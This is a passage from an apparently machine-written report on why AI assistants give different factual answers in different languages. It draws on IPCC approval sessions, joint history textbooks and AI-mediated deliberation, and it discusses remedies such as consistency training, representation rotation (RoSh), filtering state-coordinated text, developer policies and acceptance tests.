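Governments may not want to correct such an account. A negotiator can refuse a concession by pointing out that voters at home would reject it. During talks on the Panama Canal, for example, American negotiators repeatedly reminded Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

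### How governments agree on a sentence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member countries, shows how much work it takes to produce a factual text that all governments will endorse. Volunteer scientists assess the published research in reports of more than 1,000 pages each. A smaller group condenses each report into a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. After experts and governments review the drafts, governments meet for about five days to approve the summary line by line.

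*The Politics of Approval* describes these sessions. Each sentence under discussion appears on a screen at the front of the hall, and delegates propose changes. The report's authors explain the science behind the sentence and judge whether each change is consistent with the full report. Smaller groups, which may meet in a corridor, work on hard cases. Governments accept the full report as a whole rather than through this process, as IPCC (2024) explains. Afterwards, its authors can make only minor edits and changes that keep it consistent with the summary.

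Delegates work on an English text, which the panel later publishes in the UN's other official languages. The Arabic and French versions are therefore translations of one agreed wording, unlike Wikipedia's language editions.

Agreeing on that wording is slow. Quartz reports that in March 2023 Saudi Arabia asked to delete "adverse" from a reference to adverse impacts that scientists had already observed. Denmark and Chile objected that governments had approved the word before, and the word stayed.

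Many of the arguments are about which facts a short text should include. In comments on a 2014 summary, developed countries generally wanted more emphasis on present and future emissions, and developing countries wanted more on past ones. One objection to a statement that developed countries bear much of the responsibility for climate change was that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft focused too much on the years from 2000 to 2010 and ignored population. These points are compatible with one another.

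Some countries have much more say in this than others. By the chapter's count, 177 countries attended at least one of the final approval sessions, and 59% of them sent a single delegate. In the latest round of three main reports, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. The Japan Times (2023) reports that China, the United States and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that significantly altered the final summary that year. A shared text can still be slanted, but governments that might object have at least had a chance to do so.

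If somebody later changed an approved sentence, many people could notice. The delegates know what they agreed to, and the authors can check the wording against the full report. Outside organisations also attend and may comment after governments have spoken, as the Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO) did in 2023. There is less press scrutiny, because only one news organisation, Earth Negotiations Bulletin, could observe that session.

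Nobody checks an assistant's paraphrase this way. If its Arabic answer dropped "adverse" and its Spanish answer kept it, the delegates who had argued over the word would probably never know. The approved summary still limits the damage, because a reader who doubts the answer can look up the same numbered paragraph in either language.

### When facts are not the obstacle

The climate panel also shows that shared facts can achieve little when interests conflict. In October 2026 its governments failed for the sixth session running to agree on when to publish their next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) explains the main disagreement. Some governments want all three main reports finished in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's next review of progress. Others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029, so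 that the authors have more time and the schedule doesn't depend on the review. In early December the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

They have even failed to agree on the record of their own meetings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) describes a dispute over the draft reports of three earlier sessions. Germany and France wanted the reports to identify who had said what. Saudi Arabia objected to counting how many countries had supported a position, and India argued that the numbers don't matter in a body that works by consensus. The panel postponed the decision. Better information would not have helped, because they disagreed about what the record should reveal.

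Governments can also reach agreement without settling who is to blame. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan resisted calls to stimulate their economies, and the Germans complained about how much oil America imported. Everyone agreed that the world economy was in trouble, but they disagreed about whose policies were more at fault. They still reached a deal in which Germany promised a stimulus worth 1% of its national output and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam attributes the deal to a powerful minority inside each government that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. By the same reasoning, the difference Chupilkin measured in how Russian and Ukrainian answers assign blame need not prevent a ceasefire that doesn't assign any.

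Negotiators also have better sources than a chatbot. A delegate who wants to change a sentence in a climate summary has to argue from the full report or the panel's rules. Well-resourced governments consult their own experts beforehand, but poorer ones often can't. In a 2009 survey, 31.6% of the developing and transition countries that replied had not reviewed any of the reports from the two latest rounds, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Only 19 developing and transition countries replied, so the true share may be higher. A lone delegate without technical support would benefit most from asking an assistant what a paragraph means, but may also be the least able to spot a wrong answer.

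Assistants may also mirror political divisions without adding to them. The answers about Ukraine correlate with countries' UN votes, but they can't have influenced those votes, because governments cast them in 2022 and 2023, before the tested models existed. An assistant that repeats what a community already believes doesn't increase its disagreement with other communities, though it may make that disagreement harder to resolve.

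### What separate accounts can catch

Giving every community the same account also has a drawback. Suppose two communities each consult a source that is wrong on 10% of questions. If they use the same source, they share a false belief on all of those questions, and nothing alerts them to it. If they use two sources whose mistakes are independent, both sources are wrong on only 1% of questions, and exactly one is wrong on 18%. People will argue about that 18%, but they can tell from the arguments which answers to check.

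Asking one assistant in two languages provides much less protection than this, because the same model gives both answers. Asking another company's assistant may not help either, since different companies' models share some errors. Both checks also require someone to compare the answers, and few Wikipedia readers make such comparisons.

A shared belief can lead to conflict. Haas points to Van Evera's study of the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War. Military leaders in several European countries believed that attacking gave a decisive advantage, and Van Evera argues that this made them readier to strike first and so made war more likely.

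### Debate that already crosses languages

In a public debate, people have to be able to follow and answer one another, though they don't have to approve a text. The European Union tried this on a large scale in 2021 and 2022 with the Conference on the Future of Europe. Four panels, each of about 200 randomly chosen citizens from across the member states, discussed policy through interpreters in 24 languages. An online platform used machine translation so that other people could read and comment on proposals. The panels agreed on recommendations, so people without a common language can deliberate together if someone pays for the interpreting. But the panel members also heard the same speakers, so the conference doesn't show how they would have fared if each language group had arrived with a different account of the facts.

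Joint history textbooks deal with that problem directly. French and German historians wrote a single school textbook, first published in 2006, with the same content in both languages. It appeared six decades after the two countries' last war, so it may be more a result of reconciliation than a cause. Israeli and Palestinian teachers thought a single account was not possible, so they printed their two accounts side by side, with space between them for pupils to write their own. A pupil who reads both may not change their mind about 1948, but will know which claims the other side rejects. That is enough to keep each side from assuming that the other accepts its version.

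Language models can now draft statements for groups whose members disagree. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built the best-known system, the Habermas Machine. Participants first write their opinions. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly people would endorse each one. Participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the research involved 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements took account of dissenting views.

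The participants all lived in one country, so the result doesn't show that the method works between language communities. It also concerns opinions, and a group that endorses a statement about immigration policy may still disagree about how many immigrants have arrived.

Some critics doubt that consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A system that searches for wording everyone can endorse may also settle on something vague, as sometimes happens with sentences in the climate summaries. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests instead a statement that records both what the group agrees on and what it still disputes. That would suit factual disputes better because both sides could see where they disagree.

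People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would help run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Those who do join still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that this effort now limits such systems more than the technology does.

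*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced collective statements with the help of a language model. They worked first in separate groups, in Hebrew and in Palestinian Arabic, and then together in Hebrew, Arabic and English. The organisers tested whether the model's instructions and examples should be in English or in the participants' language. They used Google Translate and had native speakers refine the translated questions. They also told participants about the machine translation and asked them to write simply to reduce errors.

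These precautions address much the same problem as a cross-lingual audit, since a model that drafts differently in Hebrew and Arabic could give each side a different idea of what the other had accepted. But the participants were peacebuilders, who already wanted to find agreement, so their experience is weak evidence of how two hostile publics would respond.

### Which disputes are most exposed

Differing answers are most likely to hinder agreement when a settlement has to state the disputed fact and there is no record that both sides accept.

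| Subject | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a recent attack | High | GPT-3.5's tolls differed by language, and compensation may require a figure |
| Borders | High | Some models change sides with the language, and a treaty has to put the line somewhere |
| Origin of an epidemic | Probably high | One government may control the samples and records that could settle it |
| Responsibility for a war | High for public debate, lower for a ceasefire | Answers differ in degree, but a ceasefire can leave blame out |
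| Findings on climate change | Low | Governments have approved one text, which exists in several languages |
| Credit for an invention | Low | Answers differ, but no negotiation is likely to depend on them |

The rating for epidemics is based only on reasoning, because none of the audits described here compared assistants' answers about an epidemic's origin across languages. The case of borders is less certain than it looks, because rewording a question within one language can also change which side a model's answer supports.

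Exposure also changes with time. In the first days after an attack, investigators have not yet reported, each government has published its own figure, and an assistant may find only one side's news in the language of the question. The assistant may even miss the event, as happened in some Persian answers about the war with Iran. Governments may be deciding whether to retaliate during those days, before anyone has produced a record both sides could accept.

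## Reducing unwanted differences and checking that it worked

Before making an assistant's answers match across languages, a developer has to decide which answers should match. Some questions need the same answer in every language, some need a local answer, and for others the assistant should say that accounts differ.

### Uniform, local or disclosed answers

Questions that the evidence has settled should get the same answer in every language. A model should say that Jasenovac was an extermination camp whether someone asks in Croatian or in German. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model asked about the story of Tiananmen Square to describe the protests and massacre of 1989. The sample answer adds that China still censors discussion of them. A reply that covered only monuments and parades would break the rules, even if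 everything in it were true.

Some questions, such as which number to call for an ambulance, need a local answer. The assistant should name the country it has assumed, so that a Chinese speaker in Canada who reads "In China, dial 120" can at least see that the answer is for the wrong country.

When good sources conflict and the question is unsettled, the assistant should tell readers about the disagreement. If Hebrew reports put an airstrike's death toll at eight and Arabic reports put it at twelve, readers of both languages should see both figures and their sources. The same applies to the dispute over who invented the radio.

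Disclosure also suits most moral questions. On euthanasia, OpenAI wants its models to describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. But it wants them to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, which amounts to a uniform answer.

The choice is harder when a government denies something that the evidence supports. If a denial were enough to make a question "disputed", any government could get its version into every answer. The Croatian article on Jasenovac made this mistake by giving deniers' death tolls the same weight as historians'. Developers should judge a dispute by the evidence on each side, though the answer can still mention that a government disagrees.

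### Training for consistency

Developers can train a model on the same facts in many languages and reward it for answering correctly in each. *PolyFact* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages and two 7-billion-parameter models. No method was best at everything. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy most on questions like those in the training set. A method called DCO improved consistency most, but the improvement did not carry over when the models answered in their own words. The gains from a third method, which pooled the rewards from different languages, carried over best to such answers and to languages outside the training set, but only in the model that was already multilingual.

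People mostly get free-form answers from an assistant, so a developer who tested DCO only on the original question format would overestimate its benefit. Consistency training can also damage answers that should differ between countries, as it did in the tests by Han and colleagues. Including questions with such answers in the training might limit that damage, but the developer would have to write and check them for each country.

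### Recovering facts that a model already holds

A model may give a wrong answer in Arabic even though it has learned the right one. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the gap between languages comes from this, and tried to correct it without retraining the models. Their September 2026 study gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Half the claims were true (Colorado borders Wyoming) and half were false (Croatia borders Bulgaria). The researchers asked each model to answer TRUE or FALSE and recorded how much more likely it was to give one answer than the other.

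They scored the models with a standard measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a model leans further towards TRUE on a randomly chosen true claim than on a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 before rounding. This means they would rank about five more in every hundred pairs of true and false claims wrongly in the other languages than in English.

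The gap was much wider for the two smallest models, at 0.116 for Llama-3B and 0.130 for Mistral-7B. It ranged from 0.006 to 0.040 for the other six. In Arabic, Llama-3B scored 0.523, barely better than guessing.

The researchers then looked inside the models. A model processes a claim in a series of steps called layers, and after each layer it represents the claim as a list of several thousand numbers. For each language, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true claims from false ones using only these numbers. The probe for Arabic scored 0.871 on Llama-3B, so the numbers contained information that separated true claims from false ones, even though the model's answers hardly reflected it.

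Comparing the probe with the model's own answers splits the gap in two. If *loss* is the probe's score minus the model's score, then

gap = (probe in English − probe in other languages) + (loss in other languages − loss in English)

Weaker information accounted for 0.026 of the gap, and information that the models held but did not use accounted for 0.021, or a little under half.

A probe's success doesn't prove that a model stores a fact in a usable form. This probe was trained on 750 labelled claims built from a few sentence patterns, so it may have partly learned which places plausibly go together. It also beat the models' own answers by 0.066 in English, which means that much of its advantage is unrelated to language.

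The correction, called RoSh, assumes that a model arranges true and false claims in much the same way in every language, but that the arrangement is shifted and rotated outside English. In the study's invented example, the model classifies a claim using only the first number in its list. In English, two true claims sit at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, the same true claims sit at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The first number is now 4 or 6 for both kinds, so the model does no better than chance. The second number would separate them, but the model doesn't use it.

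RoSh moves each Arabic point to where its English counterpart would be:

corrected point = (Arabic point − Arabic average) × rotation + English average

Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), from (4, 7) gives (−1, 2). Rotating that a quarter turn clockwise gives (2, 1). The English average is (0, 0), so adding it changes nothing, and the result exactly matches the English version of the claim. The same steps move the other three points to the positions of their English counterparts.

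In real models, the researchers calculated the rotation that brought 750 claims in each language closest to their English versions. They applied it at up to three layers, chosen separately for each language, and tested the result on the other 750 claims. The average score outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Among the claims that a model judged correctly in English, the share it got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841, but DeepSeek-67B's rose only from 0.642 to 0.658.

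Control tests support the researchers' explanation. When they matched each claim with the wrong English claim before calculating the rotation, the average fell to 0.621, well below the uncorrected models' average. A random rotation did almost as badly. RoSh also improved accuracy by 5.6 points on another team's test of three other models.

It is less clear how much this would help ordinary users. All 18 sentence patterns in the study are encyclopedic, although Ahmad and colleagues describe their claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Almost three-quarters of the claims concern twin cities, borders or official languages. Some of the gap may come from clumsy wording, because the Polish versions put nouns into fixed sentences without the endings that Polish grammar requires. The study tested only TRUE or FALSE answers. RoSh needs access to a model's internal numbers, so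 only OpenAI could apply it to ChatGPT.

The study also shows auditors that a software fault can look like a language gap. DeepSeek-67B at first scored 0.501 in Chinese because faulty software had deleted every Chinese character from the questions. After the researchers fixed the software, the model scored 0.855.

### Answering through English

A simpler remedy is to translate the question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that just putting the English name of a question's subject into the question made models more accurate and more consistent across languages. But translation adds delay and errors, and Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that systems built on translation also treat languages unequally.

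More seriously, translation hides the difference between languages without removing the influence that caused it. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state-coordinated text also shifted a model's answers in other languages. Suppose this text makes a model's answers more favourable to a government by 20 points in Chinese and 4 points in English. An audit finds a difference of 16 points. If the developer then routes every question through English, the difference falls to zero, but answers in all languages are still 4 points more favourable than they would be without the state-coordinated text.

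In this example Chinese readers are better off, so the objection doesn't rule translation out. But comparing languages no longer reveals the problem. The developer would have to keep testing the model without the translation step and compare its answers with a fixed reference, such as a text by independent experts. *Cross-Model Audit* also compares each model with its competitors. This is only a partial alternative, because the models may all share the same slant.

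Routing everything through English also makes English sources the standard for everyone. A Russian reader who now usually hears about Popov would probably hear about him much less often, and a mistake in English reports would reach every language community. RoSh could carry a similar risk if someone applied it to disputed claims, because it moves every language towards English. A developer can reduce the risk by scoring each language against independent evidence instead of the English answer, so that a good Hindi source can correct an English one.

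### Filtering or labelling state-coordinated text

Removing state-coordinated text from the training data addresses the influence directly, but the filter would have to be extremely thorough. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matching documents in one open collection. A filter that caught 99% of them would leave 31,000, almost five times as many as the 6,400 articles that shifted Llama 2's answers. The remaining documents would have less effect when mixed into a far larger body of text, but nobody has measured how much less.

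Filtering out state media also removes facts, because state media report appointments, laws and floods as well as praising leaders. For some political keywords, almost a quarter of the Chinese documents matched state media text. A model trained without those documents might have less information about Chinese politics, just as the small model lost Persian facts when researchers deleted Persian sentences.

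Labelling would keep the text and mark its origin, so that a model could learn to write "according to Xinhua" instead of stating a claim as fact. It is unclear whether training on such labels would work. Labelling pages that an assistant finds in a search is easier. When the assistant cites Xinhua, it can add that Xinhua is China's state news agency. Copies on unrelated websites would still have to be identified by text matching, just as they would for filtering.

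### Using and showing sources in several languages

An assistant can also search in more than one language. For a question about an airstrike, it could look for reports in both sides' languages and in English, then check whether they agree. This requires extra searches and translation, and it helps less when a language has few pages online.

Finding the pages isn't enough, because the models that Ki and colleagues tested usually followed the article in the language of the question when two articles conflicted. Translating every page into one language before giving it to the model might weaken that preference, since the pages would no longer differ in language. The developer would still have to test this, because a translated page can keep clues to its origin.

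If the sources still conflict, the assistant can show the user both accounts, much as Omnipedia and WikiGap did for Wikipedia. The answer itself should describe the disagreement, because many chatbot users don't regularly open the links. But extra accounts make answers longer, and giving space to every fringe claim would leave readers worse informed. An assistant could give the full comparison only for conflicts that affect the answer, such as different death tolls, and leave out a one-metre difference in the height of Everest.

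### What developers promise and report

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the most specific of these policies. In products the company offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires something to be left out, the assistant must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it adds. OpenAI is testing a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum.

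Such notices would protect part of the shared baseline, because a reader who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But the notices cover only deliberate changes. Most of the differences that audits have found seem unintended, and an assistant can't announce an omission its developer doesn't know about.

The *Model Spec* also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. OpenAI wrote that rule to prevent flattery, but asking in another language is an extreme change of phrasing. The objectivity rules are weaker for products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Those companies can tell the models to argue for one side, and users may not know. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document. The August 2026 update described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concerns teenagers, false premises and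 models' limits, not language.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude names core values such as honesty and warmth but, as the company acknowledges, doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic presents its study of 20 languages as a first step towards deciding which differences to correct in training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked the study's method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining language bias.

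Developers' reports on new models mostly measure ability in each language rather than agreement between languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average accuracy of 94.0% over 42 languages on a test of general knowledge. That average could hide a very weak language, since 41 languages at 95% and one at 53% would produce the same figure. Two languages that both scored 94% could still disagree on anywhere from 0% to 12% of the questions. The card also says that output quality varies by language.

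Anthropic's test of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, addresses the question of shared facts more directly. According to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it covered 12 languages and drew on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the researchers collected them. Of the model's answers, 12.1% were wrong and 55.2% were expressions of uncertainty, which at least don't give two communities conflicting facts.

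### What outside auditors can see

Outsiders can question an assistant in any language, but they can't inspect most of what shaped its answers. Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix, so nobody outside the company can check how much state-coordinated text it contains. Outsiders also usually can't see what people ask, which they would need to build a representative set of questions.

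Anthropic has started to open up the second of these. In a pilot that began in February 2026, it let outside groups, including the AI evaluation non-profit METR, write fixed questions about a sample of real conversations. Claude reads the conversations and answers the questions. Auditors could use this system to learn which disputed events people ask about in each language, but they would have to check whether Claude reads all the languages equally well.

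OpenAI has published 596 prompts that test whether models follow its *Model Spec* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The report gives results by model and by section of the *Model Spec*, but not by language. An outside group could translate the prompts and compare compliance in, for example, English and Arabic. But the prompts cover 225 separate rules, an average of fewer than three prompts per rule, so the comparison would provide little evidence about any single rule. A GPT-5 model also scores the responses, and it may be stricter in some languages than in others.

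### An acceptance test

A developer who has tried one of these remedies should repeat the cross-lingual audit before releasing the new version. The questions must be new, because a model can learn the answers to old ones without improving on anything else. They should also be open-ended, since some gains in consistency disappear when the question format changes. An outside group could write the questions and keep them secret until the test.

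The test should include settled, local and disputed questions, and the auditor should set the pass marks beforehand. These invented results compare two remedies for an assistant that is weaker in Hindi than in English:

| | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions right in English | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| Settled questions right in Hindi | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Excess divergence on settled questions | 12 points | 3 points | 6 points |
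| Local questions right in Hindi | 80% | 62% | 80% |
| Disputed questions with the main accounts given in both languages | 40% | 35% | 60% |

A test of consistency alone would favour Remedy A, even though A achieved part of its consistency by making the English answers worse and replaced many correct Indian answers with foreign ones. People who know the local rules should mark the answers to local questions, because a judge who relies on English sources could count those foreign answers as correct. The auditor should also report refusals separately, as in the first audit.

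An auditor may need more than 1,000 questions to show that English accuracy didn't fall. Suppose the auditor puts the same 1,000 English questions to the old and new versions, and 3% of the answers change from right to wrong while another 3% change from wrong to right. The measured change in accuracy is zero, but the margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so accuracy could still have fallen by 1 point. Ruling out a fall of that size would take about 2,300 questions. With enough questions to confirm the figures in the table, Remedy B would pass, even though its English and Hindi answers still differ more than Remedy A's.
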